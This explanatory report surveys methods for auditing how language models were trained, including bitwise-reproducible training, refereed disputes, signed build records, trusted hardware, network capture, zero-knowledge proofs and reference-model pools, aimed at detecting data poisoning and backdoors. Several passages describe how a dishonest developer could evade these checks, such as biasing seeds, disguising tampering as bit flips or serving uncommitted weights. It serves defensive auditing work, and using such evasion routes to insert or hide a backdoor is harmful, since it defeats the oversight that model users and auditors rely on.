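Computers store numbers with limited precision and round the result of nearly every operation, so the order of a sum can change its total. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example with three numbers in a common 16-bit format, whose largest values are 32 apart:

(65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 1

65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 0

In the second sum, the bracket should give −65,503. The format has no such number, so the computer rounds it to −65,504 and the 1 disappears.

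Most AI training uses graphics processing units (GPUs), which split a long sum among thousands of parallel units. Different GPUs split it differently, which can change the result. Badash and colleagues had two NVIDIA GPUs add the same four products, whose true total is 0.002. The A100 returned 0.0020 and the L40S returned 0. A training step contains a vast number of such sums, and each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so small differences build up.

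*Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists several other causes. Chips can compute a × b + c as one fused operation, which rounds once, or as two operations, which round twice. Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, while NVIDIA's GPUs and ordinary processors keep them by default. Each kind of chip also has its own random number generator, so the same seed produces different numbers on different kinds of chip.

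Most training software has a deterministic mode, which gives the same result every time on the same machine with the same software. Bitwise reproducibility is stronger and requires the same bits on different hardware. A run can repeat perfectly on an A100 and still give different weights on an L40S. An auditor therefore needs a copy of the developer's cluster to repeat a run that is only deterministic, but can repeat a bitwise reproducible run on whatever machines are available.

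### How OPEN-1B works

In September 2026 the company Gensyn released OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights. Anyone can repeat any step of its pre-training on other hardware and check that the result is identical. Gensyn published the training data, the code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps.

The arithmetic runs on RepOps, Gensyn's library of reproducible operations. On every kind of chip, it adds numbers in the same fixed order, rounds after multiplying and again after adding, and treats the tiniest numbers as zero, because Apple's GPUs do so by default. It calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the sequence is the same on any machine.

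The training text also had to stay in the same order, because ordinary software reorders it when the number of GPUs changes. OPEN-1B's software uses the seed to arrange the documents in one long stream, then cuts it into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens. With R GPUs, window m goes to GPU number m mod R, the remainder when m is divided by R. For example, window 106 goes to GPU 10 in a cluster of 48 and to GPU 2 in a cluster of eight, but it belongs to the same training step in both.

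Gensyn trained the model on six nodes, each a server with eight of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs. One consumer device can repeat a step of that work by doing the 48 GPUs' shares one after another:

1. The auditor loads the weights and optimizer state from before the step and rebuilds the batch of text from the seed.
2. The device calculates the gradients for the first GPU's share, then the second's, and so on.
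3. It adds up the eight results from each node in numerical order and averages them.
4. It combines the six node averages in the same pairs as the cluster did, ((1 + 2) + (3 + 4)) + (5 + 6), and averages again.
5. It updates the weights, hashes the new state and compares the hash with the published one.

The device adds each result to a running total, so it never has to store all 48. The auditing software works on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple computers and ordinary processors.

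A matching hash shows that the step used exactly the declared data. Even one undeclared document would change the hash, so this check catches small additions that the memorization tests of Choi and colleagues could miss. The declared data could still contain poison, and about 80% of OPEN-1B's training text came from web pages.

### What exactness cost

Training on 400 billion tokens took 80,957 steps and 29.5 days, including 1.7 days lost to failures and other engineering problems. Donaghy and colleagues compared its speed with that of PyTorch, a widely used training framework, on the same design and data. The table gives tokens per second.

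| Version | One node | Six nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PyTorch, 16-bit | 288,000 | 1,136,000 |
| Reproducible, 16-bit | 23,600 | 129,100 |
| Reproducible, 8-bit | 42,100 | 217,500 |
| Reproducible, 8-bit, hashing every step | 40,000 | 169,400 |

The 8-bit reproducible version, which Gensyn used, was 6.8 times slower than ordinary PyTorch on one node and 5.2 times slower on six. Those figures understate the slowdown from reproducibility, because the reproducible version did much of its arithmetic in an 8-bit format that takes less compute. With both versions at 16 bits, the reproducible one was 12.2 times slower on one node and 8.8 times slower on six. Hashing added about six seconds to each step, which Gensyn hopes to nearly eliminate by moving the work onto the GPUs. At the speed in the table, ordinary PyTorch would have finished the same training in about four days.

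The gap narrowed on six nodes partly because the cluster had slow network connections, which slowed PyTorch more. On the fast networks of a large AI company, the gap might not narrow as much.

The model's quality was also lower. Donaghy and colleagues trained the same design in 16-bit PyTorch on the same data in the same order, and OPEN-1B's final loss was about 0.2 higher, which makes its perplexity roughly 22% higher. They had chosen 8-bit arithmetic to save time, so reproducibility caused this gap indirectly. The slow speed also limited how much text they could train on. OPEN-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, while OLMo 2 1B, trained on ten times as much text, averaged 31.9.

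### Dividing the check among volunteers

At the measured speed, one H100 would need about 15 minutes to repeat a typical step of OPEN-1B's training and well over two years to repeat all of them. Gensyn therefore proposes that many independent volunteers each certify some steps. If one volunteer starts from the checkpoint at step 4,000 and reproduces the published hash for step 4,100, and another starts from the checkpoint at step 4,100 and reproduces the hash for step 4,200, together they have verified 200 steps. If volunteers cover every stretch this way, they verify the whole run without any one of them repeating all of it.

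Gensyn published only every hundredth checkpoint, so a volunteer who wants to check step 4,050 first has to repeat the 49 steps before it. It therefore makes sense for each volunteer to repeat a whole stretch between checkpoints. The run has about 810 such stretches, and most would take about a day on an H100 and longer on a consumer device.

Donaghy and colleagues don't report how many steps outsiders have certified, and there seems to be no public tally. They describe only their own checks. The run stopped several times and restarted from an earlier checkpoint each time, and the team compared the hashes of the repeated steps. Until somebody publishes a count, an auditor should assume only that outsiders can check OPEN-1B, not that they have. If outsiders have checked only some of the steps, they could have missed poison confined to a few others, just as random sampling could.

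A tally would also need protection against false reports, such as a rule that two unrelated people must certify each stretch. RepOps is proprietary, so volunteers have to use Gensyn's own software to check Gensyn's claims. An independent version of the library that produced the same hashes would make the result more convincing.

### Cheaper ways to settle a dispute

Optimistic verification avoids checking every run by having an auditor repeat the training only if somebody challenges the trainer's result. Otherwise, the client accepts it. But an honest auditor with different GPUs gets different weights, so even an honest trainer appears to have cheated.

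Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, found an early way round this. The trainer and auditor both calculate with more digits than they need and round after each operation, which usually removes the differences between their chips' results. Rounding fails when the two results lie on either side of a rounding boundary. If one GPU gets 0.4999 and the other 0.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 0 and 1. The trainer records which way it rounded in borderline cases, and the auditor copies the choice. If the final hashes still differ, the two sides compare checkpoint hashes, halving the range each time, until they find where their runs first diverged.

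Srivastava and colleagues got exact matches across three types of NVIDIA GPU, on an image classifier with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million. Storage is the main drawback, because the trainer has to keep a log of rounding decisions for the whole run.

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, need no rounding log, because both trainers use RepOps. Suppose the hospital group pays two firms to run the same fine-tuning job of 8,000 steps, and their final hashes differ. A referee with little computing power can find out who is wrong:

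1. Each firm sends the hashes of 20 checkpoints, one every 400 steps, and the referee finds the first pair that differ.
2. The firms repeat the 400 steps before that point and send a hash for every 20th step.
3. They repeat the 20 steps in which the hashes first differ and send a hash for each one, which identifies the first disputed step.
4. They send hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation within that step. The referee finds the first operation whose outputs differ although its inputs match, and calculates it independently.

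Each firm repeats 420 steps, about 5% of the training run. The referee needs roughly a hundredth of the computing power that running the model takes. Saving 100 checkpoints instead of 20 reduces the repeated work to about 1%, but raises the storage needed for a model with 8 billion weights from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.

The method guarantees the right result if at least one trainer is honest. If both cheat in the same way, their hashes match and no dispute arises. An auditor should therefore choose the second firm without consulting the first. The client also pays for the training run at least twice, and RepOps makes each run slower. In 2025 Arun and colleagues measured a slowdown of about 60% for a small Llama model on a single A100, far below the figures for OPEN-1B. The two tests used different hardware and number formats, but the later one is the better guide to the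 cost of a full training run.

Badash and colleagues took a different approach in March 2026 with Hawkeye, a system that lets the developer train at full speed and imitates the GPU's arithmetic afterwards on an ordinary processor. NVIDIA doesn't publish all the details of that arithmetic, so the team worked them out by experiment. In one test, they gave the chip a group of very large numbers that cancel to zero, along with some very small ones. The small numbers are preserved if the chip adds up the large group separately, but some are lost to rounding if it mixes the two. By trying every possible group, the team reconstructed the order in which the chip adds.

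Hawkeye reproduced every matrix multiplication tested, on three generations of NVIDIA chip and in three number formats. To repeat these multiplications, the auditor only has to know which GPU the developer used. To repeat a whole training run, the auditor also needs the exact order of the other operations and of the sums that combine results from different GPUs. Hawkeye runs on an ordinary processor, which would be far too slow to repeat a large run. It is better suited to checking a few operations, such as the one in dispute at the end of a refereed comparison, if the developer saved the inputs and outputs.

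### Large models, crashes and reinforcement learning

OPEN-1B is tiny by current standards. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes an open training run that began in August 2026, for a model with 535 billion weights that uses 23 billion of them for each token. The run will use 18 trillion tokens. Multiplying the weights used per token by the number of tokens gives a rough estimate of over 600 times as much computation as OPEN-1B needed. Hall expects pre-training to take about three months. A 5.2-fold slowdown would stretch that to nearly 16 months, and an auditor repeating the full run on the same machines would need nearly 16 months more.

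Few developers would accept that. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, argues that AI systems should be reproducible, as some open-source software already is, but concedes that demanding this for a trillion-weight model is unrealistic for most organizations at 2026 prices. Hatta suggests starting with small specialized models and letting outsiders rebuild only parts of larger runs. Requiring exact repeats is more promising for fine-tuning, because it is much shorter than pre-training and is where an insider can most easily add poison.

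Crashes are a smaller obstacle than they used to be. A large run may stop hundreds of times, as Llama 3's did, and resume with a different number of GPUs. In PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026), engineers took a checkpoint from a billion-weight model training on 16 GPUs and resumed the run on 8, 32 and 64. With a standard data loader, the model received different text each time, but when they used a new loader called Zephon, the hash of every batch matched the original run. Zephon reproduces only the data, so reproducing the arithmetic still requires something like RepOps. An exact replay also has to account for how many GPUs were working at each step, because that determines how the cluster grouped its sums.

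Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat because the model generates its own training data. If a rounding difference changes one token in an attempt, the rest of the attempt may change, and so may the next update. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that models often give different answers to the same question even at temperature 0, where they should always choose the most likely token. According to Hatta, the lab found that the main cause was that the number of requests a server processes together varies, which changes the order in which it adds numbers. The lab's corrected software gave identical answers 1,000 times in a row but lost about 61.5% of its speed. The team behind SGLang, a program for running language models, cut the loss to about 34% and helped make a fully reproducible reinforcement learning system.

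When a model uses tools during training, their results can also make the run hard to repeat. The guide *optimizer batch replay*, for the training program retrain, explains that a timestamp or a database message can change the next prompt and everything after it, even with fixed seeds. The program can record the batch that the model learned from, so that someone can replay the update later. The replay shows that the update followed from the recorded attempts, but a dishonest developer could have written some of those attempts by hand. To detect that, the auditor would have to regenerate the attempts with reproducible software, using the recorded tool results, and would still have to trust those results.

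### Turning a repeat into a reference

Repeating the training run exactly can confirm that the suspect was trained as declared. If the hospital group's model matches the repeat bit for bit, nobody edited the weights afterwards, added undeclared examples or released a model from a hidden branch of the run, so any fault must come from the base model, the training program or the declared data. A matching repeat is useless for comparison, because it has the same weights as the suspect and therefore the same fault.

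A mismatch can be more useful. If the developer trained with reproducible software and a repeat of the declared recipe gives different weights, the auditor can find the first step where the two runs differ. The repeat is also an excellent reference model, because it has had all the declared training and none of the undeclared changes. If the tampering was undeclared, the repeat is a true clean twin. This doesn't work with ordinary software, because even an honest repeat would give different weights.

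When the poison is in the declared data, the auditor can repeat the training without it. In the hospital example, the preference arose between checkpoints 37 and 38 of 64. Suppose the auditor reads the 10,000 examples from that interval and finds 300 with suspicious praise for the firm. The auditor can restart from checkpoint 37, leave out the 300 and train to the end, which repeats about 42% of the original fine-tuning. If the new model names the firm in about 10% of answers, as checkpoint 37 did, those examples caused the jump. If it still names the firm in about 30%, the cause is elsewhere or some of the poison remains.

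The auditor should leave everything else in place to keep the new model as close as possible to the suspect. In a system like OPEN-1B's, deleting a document would shift the text in every later window, so the auditor should replace it with a harmless document of the same length. Under the seed scheme of Choi and colleagues, any such change would reshuffle the whole dataset, so the auditor should keep the old order for this experiment.

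Even then, the two models will differ in small ways unrelated to the fault, because once one update changes, every later update starts from slightly different weights. The auditor can measure this effect by training a control model, also from checkpoint 37, but replacing 300 randomly chosen ordinary examples instead. If the control still names the firm in about 30% of answers, these small differences alone don't explain the drop.

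Without reproducible software, the auditor can still train approximate repeats but has to allow for more noise. In the PyTorch experiments, training the same model on different numbers of GPUs changed one benchmark score by up to 0.82 points with a standard loader and by 0.05 points with Zephon. Differences of that size hardly matter when the auditor is looking for a preference that raises a figure from 10% to 30%, but they could hide a subtle fault.

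How much training must be repeated depends on when the poisoned data entered the run. To remove a document that entered OPEN-1B's training after 350 billion tokens, Gensyn would have to repeat only the last eighth of the run, which took about three and a half days on the original cluster. Removing a document from the first day would mean repeating nearly the whole month of training. If a developer has already fine-tuned the model, the auditor must repeat the fine-tuning as well.

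The method also depends on finding the poison. If the auditor removes 300 poisoned examples and misses another 250, the new model may have the same backdoor as the suspect, and comparing them would not reveal it. It is safer to remove everything from a suspicious source, such as all the examples one contractor supplied, than to pick out the ones that look bad. But this makes the reference model less like the suspect. In OPEN-1B, for example, code made up 12% of the training text. A model retrained without code would be free of any poison hidden there, but it would also be much worse at programming, and the auditor would have to separate that difference from the fault.

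## Signatures, trusted hardware and zero-knowledge proofs

An auditor needs the developer's data and weights to repeat a training run, and many developers will refuse to hand them over. Cryptography can provide evidence about a model's history while the developer keeps some or all of that material private. The auditor can use this evidence to check the suspect model, or to check that a proposed reference model has the history its owner describes.

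### Signing each step from dataset to release

Suppose the hospital group's vendor fine-tunes a public model on past orders. The software industry already has tools for signing programs and recording how somebody built them, and Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, apply them to language models. The model's history would build up like this:

1. The vendor hashes the dataset, the training scripts and the software environment.
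2. After training, it hashes the new weights and writes a statement linking them to those inputs. The statement also covers the settings, random seeds, type of chip, and start and end times.
3. The vendor signs the statement. The format comes from in-toto, a framework for recording who carried out each step in making a piece of software. The signature comes from Sigstore, a service that issues signing credentials and logs their use.
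4. With the finished model, the vendor publishes an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what went into it.
5. The customer's software checks the signatures and hashes before loading the model, and then admits, quarantines or blocks it.

Tan and colleagues offer a design and a plan for measuring its overhead. In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) built a working platform and timed it. A user uploads data, a model and settings, and the platform trains the model, hashes all the files and signs a bill of materials. Producing the signed record took less than 0.4 seconds on average, whether training had taken 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. These were small jobs on one consumer graphics card, and larger files take longer to hash. At one gigabyte per second, hashing a 2 TB model would take about half an hour, far less time than training it would take.

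A model usually passes through several organizations, so the auditor also needs to connect their records. In *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), each signed record includes the hash of each input's record. An auditor can start from the hospital's model and work back through the vendor's fine-tuning to the original developer's data. The records go into an append-only log, so nobody can rewrite an old one without detection.

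A signature shows who vouched for a file's exact contents. It lets an auditor detect that an intruder swapped the model file after the vendor signed it, but not that the vendor trained on poisoned data and signed the hash of a clean dataset. A neutral platform like AIBoMGen makes that deception harder because the platform hashes the data it actually trains on. The auditor then has to trust the platform's operator and the single key that signs everything. Users can't run their own code on the platform and can train only certain TensorFlow models. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that poisoned data in a valid format still gets through.

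Signatures are still useful for choosing a reference. Like a hash published early, a signature logged two years ago shows that nobody has altered the base model since. The auditor can also compare the dataset hashes in the two models' bills of materials, because a suspect and a proposed reference trained on the same files may share a fault.

### Getting a signature from the chip

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer in which a program can run without interference from the machine's owner. The chip can sign a statement of which program is running there, called an attestation:

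1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. The operator loads the training program into protected memory. The chip hashes the program, encrypts the memory and keeps other software out, including the operating system.
3. The auditor sends a random number.
4. The chip signs a statement containing the program's hash and the random number.
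5. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and the hash against that of the expected program. The random number shows that the statement is new.

The program can then hash the data it reads and the weights it produces, and sign both hashes with a key that never leaves the protected memory. If the program does what its published code describes, a developer can't train on one dataset and declare another. The same method can show which model users are talking to, if the program that answers them includes the hash of its weights in a signed statement. It could also protect a record keeper like Liu and Sharma's, which otherwise relies on scrambled code.

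Atlas runs its training pipeline in Intel's version of such an environment. In preliminary tests, fine-tuning a BERT language model and a model for ranking search results took less than 8% longer. Most of the extra time was spent producing the records. Spoczynski and colleagues also cite an earlier system that fine-tuned models such as Llama 2 in Intel's environments with less than 10% overhead.

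These environments protect the main processor, but GPUs do most of the computation in training a large model. Spoczynski and colleagues secured the transfers between processor and GPU but said that attesting the GPU itself remained difficult. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs address this with a confidential mode, in which the GPU signs a statement about its own firmware and encrypts the data it exchanges with the processor. For a run on thousands of machines, the auditor would need a valid statement from every processor and GPU, and the machines would have to protect all the traffic between them. The Atlas tests were too small to give a good estimate of the overhead at that scale.

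Another approach keeps most of the training on ordinary GPUs. The developer commits to intermediate results during fine-tuning and later repeats a random sample of the work inside trusted hardware. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that one such system added 11% to 36% overhead to training. For a model with 14 billion weights, the system also had to store 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples.

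In 2025 researchers with physical access to servers broke attestations of this kind, and Intel and AMD responded that their protections are not meant to stop physical attacks. Atlas excludes such attacks too. An attestation is therefore good evidence against tampering by a remote intruder or an engineer who never enters the data centre, but much weaker evidence against tampering by a developer who owns the building, unless an independent party guards the machines.

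### Recording the traffic between machines

An auditor who doesn't want to rely on the developer's chips can record what passes between them, as Cankaya proposes to do with recording devices on network cables. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains how two parties who distrust each other could both accept the result. They need to agree only on simple analogue parts that either side can inspect, and they check everything else by repeating calculations and comparing the answers. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes combining special-purpose hardware in data centres with a separate data centre that both sides have verified, and estimates that this could work within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

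*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) explains that a developer that produces every hash itself can invent a consistent set of hashes for a training run that never happened. An independent device on the cable makes this harder because the invented run would also have to match the traffic it recorded. In a large run, the machines exchange results at every training step, so the auditor can also count the exchanges and compare the total with the declared number of steps.

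The auditor can install its own device or run signed software on a network card in the developer's servers. The card is easier to deploy, but a well-resourced attacker might compromise its software or supply chain. Speed is a problem for both. Peigné and colleagues want to hash traffic at 400 gigabits per second or more, but NVIDIA's BlueField-3 card can hash only about 80. There is also no standard way to match the bytes on a cable to the numbers in a training step, because the communication software arranges the data differently depending on its settings.

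Network devices also can't capture traffic between GPUs inside one server. Peigné and colleagues suggest that the GPUs' confidential mode might eventually record it, but current versions lack the necessary interface and speed. Somebody could therefore insert a backdoor with a short poisoned fine-tune on a single eight-GPU server without any training traffic crossing a monitored cable. This makes network capture much better suited to pre-training.

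### Proving an update without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers in it. Such proofs depend on random tests that are much quicker than repeating the work. Suppose a developer claims that A × B = C, where A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has rows (2, 0) and (1, 5), and C has rows (4, 10) and (10, 20). The auditor picks a random vector r, such as (1, 2), and checks whether

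A × (B × r) = C × r

Here B × r is (2, 11), and multiplying that by A gives (24, 50). C × r is also (24, 50), so the claim passes. If the developer had changed the 20 in C to 21, C × r would be (24, 52) and the claim would fail. For matrices with thousands of rows, this test takes far less work than redoing the multiplication. In a zero-knowledge proof, the developer commits to the matrices first and then answers a random test of this general kind without revealing them.

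The test needs exact arithmetic, but GPUs round their results, so even an honestly computed C could fail it. Most systems therefore convert the model to whole numbers and prove a slightly different calculation from the one a GPU would normally do.

To prove a whole fine-tuning run, the developer has to connect many updates. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, do it in five stages:

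1. The developer commits to the starting model, the settings and the dataset. The entry for each example includes its source and licence.
2. For each update, it proves that the batch came from the committed dataset. It can do this without revealing which examples it chose.
3. It proves that the update turned the model with hash h₀ into the model with hash h₁, then does the same from h₁ to h₂, and so on.
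4. It folds the proofs together. Given one proof for h₀ to h₁ and another for h₁ to h₂, it produces a single proof that both are valid and that training led from h₀ to h₂.
5. The auditor checks the last remaining proof.

Folding proofs in pairs halves their number each round, so a run of 8,000 updates needs 13 rounds to produce a single proof. That final proof is 4 to 6 megabytes, and the auditor can check it in under 0.2 seconds.

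Making the proofs is the slow part. Each update, with 2,048 tokens of text, took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds to prove. At that rate, proving 8,000 updates one after another would take between 37 and 69 hours, plus the time for folding. Akgül and colleagues used LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, so far fewer weights changed than in full fine-tuning. Xia and colleagues list the model's size as unreported, which makes the times hard to compare with others.

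The field has still advanced a lot since *zkDL* (Sun and Zhang, 2023), which introduced the first zero-knowledge proof of deep learning training, for networks with tens of millions of weights. Kaizen, the system in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), could prove a training run without fixing its length in advance. It took about 15 minutes to prove each update of an image classifier, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

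Xia and colleagues ran a 2026 system, VeriLoRA, on much larger models. With 2,048 tokens of input, proving one LoRA update took 253 seconds for a model with 7 billion weights, about 11,000 times as long as the update itself. For 13 billion weights it took 327 seconds and more memory than a 40-gigabyte GPU has. At 327 seconds per update, one GPU would need a month to prove 8,000 updates. Proving pre-training is far less practical. OPEN-1B's pre-training, for instance, processed nearly five million tokens in each step and changed all of the model's weights.

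A dishonest developer can also cheat in some ways and still produce a valid proof. In Akgül and colleagues' system, the developer can prove that no source supplied more than a set share of the examples, but the developer writes the source labels itself. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, note that a developer who picks the random seed may be able to bias the model while following the training procedure correctly. Letting an outsider contribute to the seed would limit this. The proofs also worry honest developers because, as *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes, they don't hide the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

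### Could proofs cover the largest training runs?

Shavit wrote in 2023 that zero-knowledge proofs couldn't efficiently handle long training runs on models with billions of weights. According to Peigné and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reported an estimate that proving training would multiply its cost by about 500,000. They accept these judgments of existing methods but argue that a developer could train normally, commit to everything and then prove only a random sample.

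In this design, the developer commits to the data, starting weights and model design before training. At every step, it publishes hashes of six intermediate results from each layer, while a network device independently hashes the traffic. Once the hashes are fixed, the auditor picks a step and random positions in its calculations. The developer runs that step again and proves, without revealing the model design, that the numbers at those positions follow from the committed inputs. The proof reproduces the GPU's rounding, so the developer doesn't need to convert the model to whole numbers.

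Peigné and colleagues would check 4,605 random entries of each large matrix. If 1% of the entries were false, the chance of missing them all would be about 10⁻²⁰.

They estimate the cost for a model the size of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, and a training budget of $100 million:

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Making each step exactly repeatable | $1.6–8.2 million |
| Hashing intermediate results | $0.5–1.5 million |
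| Proofs for a sample of the work | About $0.33 million |
| Total | About $2–10 million |

The sample consists mostly of single operations and includes only ten complete steps out of 100,000. Proving one complete step would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours and cost about $14,000. Peigné and colleagues believe a deployable proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months.

Repeatability, the first item, appears to slow training far less than OPEN-1B's severalfold slowdown because this design requires the developer to repeat a step only on its own kind of chip. The estimate comes from a model with 7 billion weights on eight GPUs, where repeatability slowed training by 1.6% with short texts and 8.2% with longer ones. The slowdown would be larger if each layer's calculations were split among several GPUs, as is common in large runs, until somebody writes better communication software.

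Other assumptions are less secure. The proving speed is an estimate. The design covers only dense pre-training, where the model uses all its weights for every token. It would need extensions for models like Marin's, which use only some of their weights for each token, and for reinforcement learning or runs spread over several data centres. When Peigné and colleagues wrote in June 2026, nobody had produced a zero-knowledge proof of a language model's backward pass, the part of training that calculates the gradients, in a GPU's own arithmetic. They call this the riskiest part of the plan. Their first target is a model with a million weights, and they say failure there could force them to redesign the whole protocol.

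Hardware faults are another difficulty. GPUs occasionally flip a bit without reporting an error, and a run of this size might have 100 to 1,000 of these flips. An exact check can't distinguish an accidental flip from a deliberate change, so an attacker might be able to disguise tampering as a hardware fault.

Proofs of large pre-training runs remain impractical, though a sampled design could greatly reduce the computation they need if its missing parts work. Even then, it would be better at enforcing limits on computing power than at finding a backdoor. A developer that secretly trains on twice the declared data has to cheat on about half the steps, and Peigné and colleagues calculate that seven random checks of the input would expose it 99% of the time. A backdoor might need only one poisoned batch, which random checks would probably miss.

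### Proving a property of the finished model

Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove each training update by proving a property of the trained model instead. First, the auditor and developer agree on a measurement, such as how well the model predicts a set of texts. The developer then commits to the weights before the auditor reveals the texts, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. Finally, the developer proves the model's score without revealing the weights. The amount of computation doesn't depend on how long the model trained.

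With 512 tokens of text, proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The auditor could check the proof in under half a second. These times come from tests of separate operations, so a complete proof would take longer.

The method can also compare two committed models, such as a suspect and its reference. In the hospital example, the developer could commit to the suspect and to checkpoint 37, the last one before the preference for one supplier appeared. The auditor would then reveal 1,000 purchasing questions, and the developer would prove how much probability each model gave to an answer naming that supplier. At 131 seconds per question, one GPU would need about a day and a half for each model if both had 13 billion weights. The auditor would learn how much the preference had grown without seeing either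 model's weights.

The proof covers only the auditor's texts, so a backdoor with an unknown trigger would probably not affect the score. It also uses a copy of the weights converted to whole numbers, which may behave slightly differently from the original. The developer could also commit to one model and serve another. Proofs of individual answers can show that each answer came from the committed model, and they are getting faster. Xia and colleagues cite a company, Attestable, that reports proving the output of Gemma 4 31B, a model with 31 billion weights, at 53 tokens per second on one GPU. They also warn of a known trick in which a provider chooses weights that make most of a large model's calculations trivial, so the proof is still valid but the model is effectively much smaller.

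An auditor who suspects an outsider may need only signatures, which add almost no overhead. If the developer is the suspect, the auditor needs evidence that the developer can't produce alone, and most methods that provide it are slower or less mature.

| Layer | What it proves | Whom the auditor must trust | Cost | Largest demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures and build records | Who vouched for which files | The signer, and whoever holds the keys | Under 0.4 seconds per record in AIBoMGen | Small models on one consumer GPU, though signing works for any file |
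| Trusted hardware | Which program ran on which inputs | The chip maker and anyone with physical access | Under 8% in Atlas; 11–36% for repeating a sample | Fine-tuning a model with 14 billion weights |
| Network capture | That traffic between servers fits the training record | Whoever makes and installs the devices | Not yet measured | Designs only |
| Proof of each update | That the update followed from committed data and weights | The proof software and its cryptography | 327 seconds per LoRA update at 13 billion weights | Single updates at 13 billion weights |
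| Sampled proofs of pre-training | That randomly chosen calculations match the record | The proof software and the network devices | Estimated at 2–10% of the training budget | None; the design is for 405 billion weights |
| Proof of a property | That a committed model gets a certain score on the auditor's texts | The proof software and its cryptography | At least 131 seconds per 512 tokens at 13 billion weights | Main operations of a model with 13 billion weights |

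## Training new reference models on trusted machines

Signatures, trusted hardware and proofs can provide evidence of how a developer trained a model. An auditor who has the training data and recipe can instead train new models on machines the developer has never touched. The developer can't have tampered with these models directly, but any poison in the data would affect them too. Unless the auditor can repeat the original run exactly, the new models will differ from the suspect even if the developer was honest. The auditor therefore trains several, called a reference pool, and checks whether the suspect falls within the normal variation among them.

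### Why one new model is not enough

Suppose the auditor in the hospital example fine-tunes the vendor's base model on the same past orders. The new model names the favoured firm in 20% of answers, and the suspect names it in 30%. Whether that gap is suspicious depends on how much honest training runs differ from one another, which the standard deviation measures:

s = √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1))

With only one new model, n − 1 is zero and the formula for s is undefined. Suppose that model names the firm in 20% of its answers, and the auditor trains four more. If those four name the firm in 18%, 19%, 21% and 22% of answers, s is about 1.6 percentage points, and the suspect is more than six standard deviations above the average. If they name it in 12%, 15%, 22% and 31%, s is about 7.3 points, and one clean model names the firm more often than the suspect does. The auditor can't tell from the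 first model's result alone which case applies.

The auditor can estimate roughly how many new models are needed by ranking the suspect among them. A clean suspect trained by the same recipe is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so with n new models, the probability that it ranks first by chance is 1 / (n + 1). That is 50% with one new model, about 17% with five and 5% with 19. Fewer models may be enough if the suspect is far outside their range.

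Honest training runs can differ a lot. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes sets of five models fine-tuned with the same data and settings but different random seeds. In the most extreme case, a model's score for harmful answers was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

Models differ more when they are pre-trained separately than when they are only fine-tuned separately. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared 150 models by which harmful prompts they refused. The refusal patterns had an average correlation of 0.984 among models fine-tuned separately from the same pre-training run, and 0.811 among models from different pre-training runs on the same data. Repeating a run with its original seed on other hardware made the models barely more similar. If the auditor trusts the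 suspect's base model, it is therefore the best starting point for the reference models, because a small fault is easier to see when they differ less from each other.

A single new model might also be an outlier. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy was generally consistent, but two of the ten models at the largest size were outliers, and both had sudden spikes in error during training. An auditor who trained only one model of that size would have had a one in five chance of getting an outlier and might have taken it for normal.

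### The mystery shopper's test

Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, use this idea to test companies that train models to order. A consumer protection authority poses as a customer to find out whether the provider adds a semantic backdoor, which makes the model put natural images from outside its task into a class the attacker chooses. For example, a model meant to recognize animals and vehicles might label pictures of fruit as horses. The images have no added pattern that a detector could search for, and the model is as accurate as a clean one on ordinary images.

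The test works like this:

1. The authority chooses a dataset and a complete training recipe, including the model's design.
2. On its own machines, it trains 14 clean models that differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the data.
3. It trains 14 poisoned models, adding unrelated images to one randomly chosen class in each. It doesn't know what backdoor the provider might use.
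4. It orders the same training from the provider and receives the suspect.
5. For each class, it generates ten images that the suspect confidently puts in that class but that differ, in the suspect's internal activity, from a real example.
6. It runs the suspect and each clean model on these images and measures how far apart their scores are.
7. It takes the median of the suspect's distances from the clean models and compares it with a threshold.

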